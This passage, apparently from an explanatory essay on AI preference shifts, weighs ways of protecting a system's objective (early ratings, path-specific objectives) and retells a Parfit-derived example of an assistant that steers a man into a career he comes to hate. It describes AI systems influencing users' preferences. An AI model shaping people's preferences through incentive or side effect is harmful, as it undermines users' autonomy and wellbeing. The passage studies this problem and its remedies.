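Developers can also protect an objective that comes from people, for instance by using only ratings from before deployment or from people who have never used the system. But early ratings go out of date, much as a fixed environment does, and people who have never used the system may not want what its users want.

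One advantage of objective-side remedies is that some, such as path-specific objectives, can remove a system's incentive to cause a shift, whereas most environment-side remedies leave that incentive in place.

Even then, a system can influence people as a side effect of pursuing what its objective rewards. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An AI assistant that judges everything by his original ambition is not rewarded for changing his preferences. But it still encourages him to write because he wanted to be a poet, and he becomes one and hates it.
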